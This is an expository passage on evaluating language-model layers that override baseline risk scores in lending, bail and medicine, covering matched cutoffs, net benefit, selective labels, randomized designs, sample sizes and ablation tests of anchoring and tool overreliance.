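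The assumption about the layer's inputs fails if the model reads material that was not used to compute the score, such as a loan officer's notes. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, call this side information and describe experts as distinguishing cases that look the same to an algorithm. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that a more sophisticated algorithm may not make up for information missing from its data. Access to additional information is the strongest reason to expect a layer to help, but it does not guarantee an improvement. The counselors in Sarbin's study had interviews and personality inventories and still did no better than a clerk with two numbers.

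A language model also brings knowledge from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. This might seem to be information the score lacks. But general knowledge, such as which cancers kill quickly, is the same for every patient. It can only help the model turn a patient's facts into a better probability, and if the score already gives the true probability, there is no better one to find. So pretraining helps only where the score is imperfect. (A model that had memorized what happened to a particular borrower would be an exception, but it would also invalidate the test.)

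How much a language model can add depends on how good the score already is. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) found that language models estimated typical cancer survival times fairly well but ranked individual patients less accurately than a statistical model fitted to patient records, for every cancer type tested. In *TimeSeek* (2026), models were most competitive with prediction markets when the price was near 50% and least competitive when it was close to 0% or 100%. This fits the idea that models help where the baseline is weak, though a price of 50% can also be correct, as it would be for a coin toss.

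### The matched cutoff

A bank can check a language model layer without running a regression. It moves the score's own cutoff until the score reclassifies as many cases as the layer did, then compares the outcomes. A cutoff can move in only one direction at a time, so the bank does this separately for new approvals and new declines.

In the lending example, instead of using the model's 60 approvals and 40 declines, the bank could have approved the 60 applicants who most narrowly missed the cutoff and declined the 40 who most narrowly passed it.

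| | Defaulters among the model's picks | Defaulters among the score's nearest cases | Change in cost, model | Change in cost, moved cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 more approvals | 12 | 11 | +12 | +6 |
| 40 more declines | 8 | 5 | −8 | +10 |

The model's approvals did better than approvals chosen at random, but slightly worse than those from a lower cutoff, so the score alone could explain all of that improvement. Only the declines, or high-side overrides, look informative, since the model caught 8 defaulters and a higher cutoff would have caught 5. Keeping only those overrides gives a cost of 332 units, compared with 340 for the score alone.

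The counts are very small, and the approvals differ by only one defaulter and the declines by three. If each of the model's 40 declines had the same one-in-eight chance of being a defaulter as the score's nearest cases, the model would still catch 8 or more defaulters about 12% of the time. The score's count of 5 is also uncertain, which weakens the evidence further. A result of 80 against 50 in 400 declines would be hard to attribute to chance. The bank also picked the better half of the overrides after seeing the results, so it should confirm the saving on new applicants before relying on it.

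The layer may add information even if its decisions only tie with the matched cutoff. For example, the model may have approved people far below the cutoff, among whom the score predicted 18 defaults and only 12 occurred. It would then have identified applicants who were safer than their scores implied but still too risky to accept. The emergency physicians were in a similar position. Admitting everyone with a score above 0 would have admitted 88% of patients, close to the physicians' 86%, and been right about as often. Only the comparison of identical patients revealed what the physicians knew. The matched cutoff tests whether the layer's decisions, as they stand, are better than simply moving the cutoff, while the regression tests whether those decisions contain useful information that the score lacks.

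### Similar patients and fewer predicted deaths

A study from November 2026 shows how a moved cutoff can be mistaken for better judgment. Earlier researchers had reported that language models predict cancer outcomes better if the prompt includes the records of similar past patients. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, using 14,164 records from one Boston medical center, covering 11 types of cancer. The model, Qwen3-8B, read a patient's discharge summary and predicted whether the patient would die within 90 days. The researchers evaluated it on 5,666 held-out records, and the patient had died in 16% of these cases.

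Some prompts contained only the patient's own note. Others first gave the notes and outcomes of five earlier patients, either the five most similar or five chosen at random. The usual prompt without examples also had a differently worded question, so the researchers added a version of it that used the wording of the prompts with examples.

| What the model saw | AUC | Predicted to die | Accuracy |
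|---|---|---|---|
| Note alone, original wording | 0.828 | 69% | 46.9% |
| Note alone, matched wording | 0.858 | 36% | 75.1% |
| Note and five random patients | 0.809 | 18% | 82.7% |
| Note and five similar patients | 0.818 | 18% | 82.8% |
| Note alone, matched wording, fitted threshold | 0.858 | 9% | 86.5% |

Showing the model examples of similar patients raised its accuracy a great deal, but examples of random patients raised it just as much, and both made the model worse at ranking patients by risk. Given the note alone, the model predicted death far too often. The examples lowered its predicted death rate to near the true rate, which raised accuracy because most patients survive. Fitting a threshold to the scores from the note alone raised accuracy more than the examples did.

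Even that gain means little, because predicting survival for everyone would have been right in 83.6% of cases, more than with either kind of example. The fitted threshold beat this figure but was worse at identifying those who died. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivals correctly predicted, fell from 0.75 to 0.65.

Zhan and colleagues also used a regression to test how much the model's answers depended on its answer from the note alone and on the number of deaths among the five examples. With similar patients, the standardized weights were 0.55 for the model's own reading and 0.43 for the death count. Similar patients tend to have similar outcomes, so the count is a real but weak clue, with an AUC of 0.72 on its own, far below the 0.86 from the note. Even with random patients, whose outcomes are unrelated to the patient being assessed, the count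 had a weight of 0.17. The researchers formed this explanation after seeing part of their data, and they note that the examples also lengthened the prompt from about 2,700 to 16,000 tokens, which may also have made the predictions worse.

A better method of finding similar patients raised the AUC to 0.836, clearly higher than with random examples but still lower than with the note alone. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, also ranked patients best without examples. The earlier study used other models, longer time horizons and shorter, summarized examples, and it did find better ranking for one cancer. But it didn't compare similar patients with random ones, so we can't tell whether similarity caused the improvement.

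The same study gives a good example of added information. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the words in the discharge summaries, then used a regression like the one above to combine its score with the language model's score from the note alone. They chose the weights on one set of patients and tested them on another. The combination raised the classifier's AUC in all 11 cancers, by 0.032 on average. Both scores were based on the same notes, so the gain came from information in the notes that the classifier had not captured.

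Pretraining probably explains part of this. A separate predictor trained on the language model's internal state needed about 500 labeled patients to do as well as the model's own answer, which used none. A hospital with a hundred past cases might therefore gain more from layering a language model over its score than one with several thousand.

### Net benefit

The matched cutoff compares two systems at one exchange rate between errors. Banks and doctors differ over that rate, and it can change over time. Net benefit extends the comparison to a range of rates:

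net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of people and t is the break-even rate, which this literature calls the threshold probability. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare net benefit to a trader's profit, with true positives as income, false positives as expenses, and the threshold as the exchange rate between them. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold.

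In lending, a true positive is a defaulter the bank declines, and a false positive is a good applicant it declines. At the example's costs, t is one in six, so t/(1 − t) is one fifth. The score declines 60 defaulters and 140 good applicants per 1,000 applicants, so its net benefit is 0.060 − 0.140/5 = 0.032. Declining 32 defaulters and no good applicants would have the same net benefit. Approving everyone has a net benefit of zero, and declining everyone has a net benefit of −0.08.

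*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains that a model beats acting on no one if the event rate among the people it flags is above the threshold, and beats acting on everyone if the rate among the people it clears is below the threshold. The scorecard meets both conditions, since 30% of the applicants it declines would default, compared with 5% of those it approves.

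*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* treats a yes-or-no verdict as a predicted probability of 1 or 0, so the same people stay flagged at every threshold. A score's cutoff can be moved to suit a new threshold, and a fair comparison allows for this. The next table gives net benefit per 1,000 applicants, with the score at the best of three cutoffs: the original, one that approves 60 more people, and one that declines 40 more.

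| A default costs | Score, best of three cutoffs | All the model's overrides | Its approvals only | Its declines only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 lost customers | 18.7 | 14.7 | 17.3 | 10.7 |
| 5 lost customers | 32.0 | 31.2 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| 10 lost customers | 47.5 | 43.6 | 38.8 | 50.8 |

In the top row, the model's approvals beat the original cutoff, which has a net benefit of 13.3 there, but a lower cutoff saves more. A bank that compared the layer only with its existing cutoff would credit the model with a gain that lowering the cutoff would also have achieved. In the other two rows, the model's declines do better than any of the three cutoffs, as we would expect if the model added information, though this result is subject to the same small counts.

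Net benefit also reflects calibration errors that the AUC misses. If a model's probabilities were all divided by ten, its AUC would stay the same, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would be told it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy. *Decision curve analysis* cites two real prostate cancer models where the one with the better AUC (0.67 against 0.61) was also somewhat miscalibrated, so the AUC alone couldn't show which to use. If a baseline score is miscalibrated, a layer may show a gain just by correcting its probabilities, so the bank should recalibrate the score before making the comparison.

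A bank deciding whether to add a layer has to judge how large a gain in net benefit is enough. Vickers and colleagues argue that classical decision theory favors the option with the highest expected value, whether or not the difference is statistically significant, just as someone choosing between two bus routes would take the one that has been faster on average. They add that this leaves out the time and trouble of using a model. At the original costs, the model's declines add 1.6 in net benefit per 1,000 applicants over the score, or 8 cost units, and this gain has to exceed the cost of running a language model on all 1,000 files.

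## Judging overrides when outcomes are missing

The lending example has so far assumed that the bank knows how every applicant would have turned out. In practice, the bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it gives them a loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes are seen. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives hiring as another example, because an employer sees the job performance only of the people it hires.

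### A declined loan and a treated patient

Suppose the bank follows the model's 100 overrides. It approves 60 applicants the score would have declined, and 12 of them later default. It also declines 40 applicants the score would have approved. Of those 40, 8 would have defaulted and 32 would have repaid, but the bank never learns this.

The 60 low-side overrides, all approvals of applicants with low scores, have a default rate of 20%. The fair comparison is with the break-even rate of one in six, which they miss only narrowly, because the alternative was to decline these applicants. The bank's other loans default at a rate of about 4%, but they are a poor comparison because the model chose the override applicants from people with low scores.

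High-side overrides tend to look better than they are. A declined loan never shows up as a loss, so recorded defaults can only fall as the bank declines more people. If the model had picked its 40 declines at random from the applicants the score approved, the bank would have recorded about 2 fewer defaults, and the 38 good customers it turned away would not appear in its accounts.

An analyst might estimate the missing outcomes from approved applicants with similar scores. This assumes that among people with the same score, those the model declined were no riskier than those it approved. That amounts to assuming the model adds no information beyond the score, when the bank wanted to find out whether it does.

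Using more of the applicant's file helps only partly. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates if outcomes are missing at random given the recorded facts, and if every kind of case had some chance of either decision. A bank can record everything a language model reads, which makes the first condition more plausible than it is for a human reviewer. But the second condition fails if the model always declines applicants whose employer is closing, because there are no approved ones to learn from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for selection often fail even if no relevant fact is hidden.

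In medicine, the hospital usually sees an outcome, but treatment may have changed it. Suppose the model escalates a patient with a low HEART score, doctors treat him, and he has no heart attack. The treatment may have saved him, or he may never have needed it. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls this an intervention effect and distinguishes it from selective labels. If evaluators count every treated patient who stays well as a false alarm, they will underrate escalation most where treatment works best. If the model instead de-escalates a patient who goes home and dies, the override looks like a fatal mistake, though he might have died in hospital too.

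### Only disagreements matter

If the score and the model would both approve an applicant, she gets the same loan under either system, and her outcome cancels out of the comparison. Therefore:

change in average cost = share of cases in dispute × average change in cost among disputed cases

In the example, 900 of the 1,000 applications cancel out, so the net value of −4 depends only on the other 100. Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2021) make the same argument about medical tests in *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs*. Patients can be expected to fare differently only where the two tests disagree. The argument holds only if the model affects outcomes solely through the decision. If the model's written explanation leads a doctor to watch an admitted patient more closely, outcomes can differ even where the decisions agree.

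The bank can find the disputed cases by running the model silently, storing its recommendation on every application while the score makes the decisions. The 40 applicants the score approves but the model would have declined still get loans, so the bank sees that 8 of them default and can value the high-side overrides without an experiment. It doesn't learn how the 60 applicants the score declined would have repaid. In medicine, running the model silently leaves outcomes missing for overrides in both directions, because the hospital sees only what happened under the score's decision, not what would have happened under the model's.

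### Randomly assigning cases

One remedy is to randomly assign each application to the score alone or to the score plus the model. Suppose each group gets 1,000 applications and the outcomes match those in the example.

| | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 760 | 40 | 200 |
| Score plus model | 776 | 44 | 180 |

The bank has every number in this table. It doesn't know how many of the declined applicants would have repaid, but it doesn't need to, because random assignment gives both groups the same number of good applicants on average. If the bank approved 16 more of them in one group, it must have declined 16 fewer. So the model's overrides changed the cost by 4 × 5 − 16 = +4 units, the same answer as when every outcome was known.

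This reasoning comes from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They show that an experiment can measure the difference in cost between two systems even though it can't measure the cost of either one. If a default costs c times as much as a lost customer, then:

change in average cost = c × (change in share approved and defaulting) − (change in share approved and repaying)

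The result rests on three assumptions:

- Adding the model affects the outcome only through the decision. A bank would violate this if it also charged the model's picks a different interest rate.
- Chance alone determines which system handles a case, at least among cases with the same recorded facts.
- Every case could have gone to either system.

They also assume that the assignment of one case doesn't influence the decision in another. People may violate this assumption by learning from a score and applying the lesson to later cases, so some researchers randomize decision-makers instead of decisions. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) found both designs common in published trials. A language model that starts each application afresh carries nothing over, so a bank can randomize applications without violating this assumption.

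### Randomizing only the disputed cases

Comparing whole groups is wasteful if nine applications in ten would get the same decision anyway. The bank can run both systems on every application, act on the decision where they agree, and choose between them at random where they disagree. *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers* (Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues, 2011) describes how to plan a medical trial this way. The design also gives separate results for each direction of disagreement, so a hospital might learn to follow the model when it de-escalates but not when it escalates.

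Staff may behave differently if they know a case is in dispute. According to *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, this could influence treatment choices and make it harder to recruit patients. Hot and colleagues describe hiding the dispute by running both tests on everyone but revealing only one result, chosen at random. A bank whose system decides automatically can do the equivalent by randomizing all applications and storing the model's verdict in both groups. It can then compare the groups on the disputed cases alone.

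### Approving a random share of declines

A bank can also approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally decline. If it approves 5% of the 200 applicants the score declines, it lends to 10 more people per 1,000 applicants. About 3 of them will default, and the net cost will be 8 units. Only about 3 of the 10 will be people the model wanted to approve. Tossing a coin for each of the 60 disputed declines instead reveals the outcomes of about 30 such people, at a net cost of 6 units.

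The random sample may also justify its cost in other ways. Because it includes people whom both the score and the model would decline, the bank can use it later to refit the scorecard or test a different model. A hospital could hardly send home random patients whom both systems rate as high risk. Randomizing disputed cases is easier to defend, since there is real doubt about which decision is better.

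### Bounds without an experiment

If no experiment is possible, the bank can calculate the best and worst cases. The model's 60 override approvals are known to have added 12 units of cost. Its 40 override declines added 40 units if all of those applicants would have repaid, and saved 200 if all would have defaulted. The total change in cost is therefore between +52 and −188 units, so the bank can't tell whether the model helped.

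A break-even figure is more useful. The overrides at least break even if 9 or more of the 40 declined applicants (22.5%) would have defaulted. The bank can then judge whether that rate is plausible, given that applicants approved by the score default at an overall rate of 5%. Recording the model's overrides on a later batch without applying them would provide a direct estimate.

### The Dane County bail trial

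Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person without a deposit or demands cash bail. A fixed formula, the Public Safety Assessment, computes risk scores from age and criminal history, and a fixed rule turns them into a recommendation. In 1,891 first-arrest cases, the researchers randomly chose whether to show the judge this recommendation. They counted two kinds of error, which were releasing someone who then committed a new offense and demanding cash bail from someone who would not have committed one if released.

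Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change either error rate. The judge agreed with the formula somewhat more often when shown its recommendation, but still departed from it in about a quarter of cases.

This comparison shows whether the score helps the judge. A layered system raises the question of whether the judge improves on the score, and answering that directly would require a group of cases that the formula decided alone. The trial had none, so the researchers calculated bounds on how the formula would have performed. The bounds were narrow enough to show that the formula alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. The judge's unaided decisions were better overall if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed offense. At lower ratios the results were inconclusive, and the formula was not clearly better at any ratio tested.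 Using the same inputs as the formula, decisions generated by Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, also called for unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's did.

The formula's cutoff may explain part of its poor performance. According to counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in 25%. A more lenient cutoff would have reduced unnecessary bail but increased missed offenses. The researchers describe their results as an illustration because the data cover only about 40% of the enrolled cases.

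Their definition of a correct decision depends only on what would have happened without the intervention, so treating a patient who would die either way counts as correct. This limitation matters more in medicine. Judging whether treatment would have helped requires stronger assumptions.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied human overrides without an experiment, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

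The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm, using a cutoff at which it would release the same share of defendants as the judge. They measured misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. But some defendants the algorithm would have released were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved.

To estimate the missing outcomes, the researchers relied on a rotating schedule that assigned judges to cases almost at random:

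1. They took all defendants below a given risk score.
2. For each judge, they calculated the share of these defendants released and the misconduct rate among those released.
3. They fitted a line through the 62 judges and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where no outcome would be missing. The line's value there estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group.
4. They repeated this for other risk scores, to cover the range of release rates among the judges.

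The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8% for defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, who made up just over 80% of the total. A judge who released the same share therefore had to keep misconduct below 13.8% to beat the algorithm. The estimated rate for all defendants was 14.7%, which is also the rate that releasing people at random would produce.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than random release. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The 90% estimate depends on extending the line correctly, but the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was still at least 87% when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for the rest. Best- and worst-case bounds that ignored how the court assigned judges would have put that share anywhere from 0% to 98%.

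The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, but the standard error is 6.1 points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. The evidence that judges differ in skill is stronger, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and used the facts available to it in much the same way, but they seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges gave more weight to race and other demographic factors. The weaker judges also put too much weight on details such as an out-of-state address, and detained more low-risk people after hearing an unrelated case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Former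 police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but experience, gender and political party made no clear difference. These contrasts are only suggestive, since the "better" group included any judge with less than a 90% estimated chance of being worse than the algorithm.

The two bail studies seem to disagree about whether judges or formulas do better, but they cover different places, use different formulas, and make different comparisons. The Dane County trial compares decisions at the formula's own cutoff, while Angelova and colleagues control for differences in strictness. A judge can beat a formula that is too strict and still be worse at ranking defendants by risk.

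### From many judges to one model

The comparison at equal release rates can be applied directly to a language model, but the method of recovering missing outcomes can't. That method requires many decision-makers with different release rates, and a bank that runs one model on every file has only one decision-maker. The bank could create the variation by randomly assigning applications to stricter and more lenient versions of the model, but that would be an experiment.

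The 90% figure is also weak evidence of how likely a model is to fail. A model that sees one file at a time can't overreact to yesterday's case, though it can give too much weight to an out-of-state address. It also can't use information it isn't given, and the better judges apparently gained their advantage from facts outside the algorithm.

Consistency makes a model's mistakes both more dangerous and easier to fix. When 62 judges share the cases, one judge's recurring error affects only a fraction of them. A model may repeat the same error on every similar file, but the bank can rerun old files to find the pattern and then block that kind of override. If the provider updates the model, the old test results may no longer apply.

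### How many overrides a test needs

Suppose 56% of the overrides are right, as in the lending example, and both kinds of error cost the same. The bank wants an 80% chance of detecting that the share differs from 50%, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate. It needs:

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.56 × 0.44)]² ÷ 0.06² ≈ 540 overrides

At an override rate of 10%, the bank would need 5,400 applications. If the true share were 53%, it would need about four times as many.

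Elzner, Pepić and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*, use the same division to plan a hypothetical trial of two tests for blocked fallopian tubes. Detecting a difference between success rates of 58% and 48% would take 780 women with conflicting results. The tests would disagree for only 8.4% of women, so the trial would have to enroll 9,286. They suggest using the overall success rate, which doesn't reveal which test is ahead, to update the sample size partway through the trial.

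Missing outcomes increase the number of cases needed to judge overrides. With the approval and default rates in the lending example, a bank that settles each dispute by coin toss and never sees how declined applicants turn out needs about 890 disputed cases, or 8,900 applications. If it compares whole groups without identifying the disputed cases, it needs about 62,000 applications, because chance differences among the undisputed ones obscure the effect.

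Unequal costs increase the required sample further. At the example's original costs, the bank has to distinguish a 20% default rate from the break-even rate of one in six, which takes about 1,000 overrides with known outcomes on each side. Collecting the low-side overrides takes about 17,000 applications if the bank approves every disputed applicant, and 34,000 if it approves half of them at random. The high-side overrides take about 26,000 applications, but the bank can collect those outcomes by recording the model's overrides without acting on them.

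## Removing or changing the score to see what drives the verdict

A bank may need tens of thousands of applications to learn whether a language model's overrides save money, but it can find out what drives them without waiting for outcomes. It reruns old applications with one part of the prompt removed or changed and checks whether the verdict changes. Researchers call this method ablation.

### The procedure

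Suppose a hospital gives a model a risk score and a doctor's notes, and asks for the probability that the patient is having a heart attack. For each of a few hundred past patients, an evaluator runs:

1. the original prompt several times, to measure how much the answer varies when nothing changes (the noise floor)
2. the prompt without the score
3. the prompt with a false score, at several values above and below the true one
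4. the true score with another patient's notes
5. the original prompt with an irrelevant change, such as a different room number (the placebo).

The evaluator also repeats each altered prompt and compares the averages. The rest of the wording should stay the same, because in the cancer study with similar patients, rewording the question alone nearly halved the number of deaths the model predicted.

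Lu and Zhang's *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) used both controls to study how news articles affect small models that forecast real events. They first ran each forecaster twice on 500 questions without changing anything. For one forecaster, the two runs differed by 0.06 on average, and 12% of the forecasts crossed 0.5. With a model like that, an evaluator who changed the score, ran each file once and saw 12% of the verdicts flip would have no evidence that the score mattered.

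The placebo matters because adding any text can move an answer. When Lu and Zhang added five balanced articles to each question as a placebo, the same forecaster's probabilities rose by 0.036 on average. Relative to that placebo, articles that pointed to "yes" raised the probabilities by 0.179, and articles that pointed to "no" lowered them by 0.133. Without the correction, the effects were 0.215 and 0.097, which would make the "yes" articles look more than twice as persuasive.

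Placebo effects, the changes in a model's output caused by adding uninformative details, vary a great deal. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, how likely intensive-care patients were to need a ventilator within a day. Neutral additions to the record didn't change its estimates, and repeating known facts moved them by 0.7 points on average. But in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026), clinically irrelevant details shifted models' hospitalization risk scores in nearly all settings, and a few were enough. A hospital therefore has to measure the placebo effect on its own prompt.

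### The weight on the score

The false scores give a simple measure of influence:

weight on the score = change in the verdict ÷ change in the score

A weight of 0 means the score has no effect on the model's estimate, and a weight of 1 means the estimate changes by as much as the score does. Suppose the evaluator raises the score from 12% to 30% and the model's average estimate rises from 15% to 27%. The weight is then 12 ÷ 18, or 0.67.

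The evaluator then restores the true score and swaps in another patient's notes, and the estimate moves by 1 point. Reruns of the same prompt have a standard deviation of about 2 points. With five runs of each version, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.3 points. The 12-point change is far too large to be chance, but the 1-point change could easily be chance.

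If the model wrote that the crushing chest pain described in the notes determined its estimate, that explanation is unsupported. It could still be true, because the other patient's notes may have suggested a similar risk. The evaluator should choose notes that suggest a low risk and repeat the swap across many patients.

The run without the score checks the weight. If the model blends the score with its own reading of the notes and gives the score two-thirds of the weight, its own reading must be 21%, since ⅔ × 12 + ⅓ × 21 = 15 and ⅔ × 30 + ⅓ × 21 = 27. The model should then return about 21% when it sees no score. If it returns 35% instead, both of its estimates with a score are about 5 points lower than the blend predicts, so showing it any score at all lowers the estimate.

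Psychologists use a similar measure for people, called the weight of advice. It divides how far a person moves their forecast toward the recommendation by the gap between their first forecast and the recommendation. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports values of 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. In the hospital example, moving from the model's own reading of 21% to 15% covers 6 of the 9 points between that reading and a score of 12%, which again gives 0.67.

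If the layer outputs only "approve" or "decline", the evaluator can measure the share of runs that end in approval. That share may change sharply at the bank's cutoff and very little elsewhere, so a weight estimated from one pair of scores can be misleading.

### Four patterns

Comparing the effect of false scores with the effect of swapped notes gives four possible results.

| The verdict follows | What the layer is probably doing |
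|---|---|
| The score only | Restating the baseline, perhaps on a different scale |
| The notes only | Giving a separate opinion and ignoring the score |
| Both | Combining the two, well or badly |
| Neither | Giving a default answer, or responding to something else in the prompt |

A layer that follows only the score can't add information, however much it writes about the notes. One that follows only the notes may still be useful, but the hospital should then combine its output with the score by formula instead of describing it as a review of the score. The literature-screening model was close to this second case, since it disagreed with the classifier's labels about as often whether or not it had seen them.

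Changing the score and the notes one at a time can lead an evaluator to conclude wrongly that neither matters. If a patient has a high score and alarming notes, either may be enough for the model to recommend admission, so the verdict would stay the same when only one is changed. Running a fourth version, with both changed, reveals this.

### Anchoring on earlier scores

Giving a score a high weight is rational if the score is accurate. Anchoring means giving a number shown in the prompt more weight than its accuracy warrants. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic demonstration of anchoring in people, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The group that saw 10 estimated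 25%, and the group that saw 65 estimated 45%. The estimates differed by 20 points and the wheel's numbers by 55, so the wheel had a weight of 20 ÷ 55, or 0.36, when it should have had none because its number was irrelevant to the question.

Kapetanovic and colleagues ran a similar test on language models that grade text. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 or more counting as acceptance. Some prompts contained only the text, and others added a note that it was a revision. A third version included the note, an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew these earlier scores at random from below 4, so the scores carried no information about the text. The full experiment took 192,000 calls.

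| Model | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The changes are differences between results from the prompt with an earlier score and results from the prompt with the text alone. Scores fell clearly for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, and the two increases in acceptance could be chance. Gemma's scores hardly moved, yet it lost more acceptances than DeepSeek-R1, because a small shift can change many verdicts when many texts are near the threshold. The average drop in score was 0.34 for factual answers, 0.32 for summaries and 0.28 for creative writing, but only 0.05 for code reviews.

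The weight alone does not capture the full effect of including an earlier score. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1's average score dropped from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score, but whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. On a summary, telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier score cut the weight from 0.27 to about zero, but the total drop was still 0.46, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. An evaluator who compared only different false scores would have concluded that the instruction worked, because seeing that it had failed required a run without a score.

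The study can't show that the number itself caused the drop, because the same prompts also added an attempt number. The researchers say that separating the two effects would take a placebo, a matching prompt with an irrelevant number, which the study didn't include. The models also couldn't know that the earlier scores were random. A low score from a previous reviewer would normally suggest that a text has problems, so lowering the grade may have been a reasonable response to a misleading prompt.

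A further experiment came closer to a layered system. A small classifier labeled 441 messaging campaigns as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and GPT-4.1 then judged the same campaigns. On the 222 that the classifier got wrong, GPT-4.1 chose the right label 21.6% of the time on its own but only 11.3% of the time when it saw the classifier's label. On the 219 that the classifier got right, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label chosen at random, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. An instruction to disregard the earlier label did help here, since accuracy was then 74.4% whether or not GPT-4.1 saw the wrong label.

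The experiment gave GPT-4.1 only wrong labels, so it measures the harm from following the classifier when it is wrong but not the benefit from following it when it is right. On its own, GPT-4.1 was right on about 215 of the 441 campaigns. With the classifier's real labels, it would match that total if its accuracy on the 219 correctly labeled campaigns rose from 76% to about 87%. That seems possible, but nobody tested it.

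### A false risk score

Zeng and Zhang's study comes closest to testing a model with a false risk score. They used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. They kept the current measurements fixed and told the model that the earlier risk estimate was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Going from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26.2 points, a weight of 0.33. They repeated the test with the risk of needing drugs to support blood pressure and found a weight of 0.31. The prompt presented the number as the model's own earlier assessment, so the weight on a named hospital score could differ.

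The researchers also kept the earlier estimate fixed and changed the breathing measurements. A strong deterioration raised the model's estimate by 45 points, and an equally strong improvement lowered it by 26. The model therefore used both the earlier estimate and the measurements, but it responded more strongly to deterioration than to improvement. Part of this gap arose because low estimates have more room to rise than to fall, though a gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

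Zeng and Zhang report that misleading earlier estimates increased the average error by 26.2 points compared with accurate ones. This is the same result in another form. If the patient did not need a ventilator, the error is the estimate itself, so raising the estimate by 26.2 points adds the same amount to the error. Lowering the estimate has the same effect for a patient who did need one.

A weight of 0.33 on the earlier estimate was too high here, because the researchers had assigned that estimate without regard to the patient. But the model's own estimates had an AUC of only 0.545, barely better than guessing. If a hospital had an accurate score, a model this weak should give it nearly all the weight, and 0.33 would be far too low. Warning the model that the earlier estimate might be wrong barely reduced the estimate's influence and slightly increased the errors.

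### Wrong results from calculators and code checkers

A calculator result is an extreme kind of baseline output because it should always be right. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and a tool that ran their code. They then changed each number the tool returned by between 1% and a factor of two, and also reversed its sign in half the problems. On problems the models had solved correctly without the tool, the models gave the altered number as their answer 33.5% of the time. The rate ranged from 4.7% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.2% for GPT-5.4-nano, which could solve 94% of the problems unaided. The same numbers had much less influence when they came from the user.

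Hospital agents, which look up and update patient records, have similar trouble. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, fed faulty tool responses to nine model configurations. The agents failed in 32% to 68% of runs on tasks they had completed when the tools worked.

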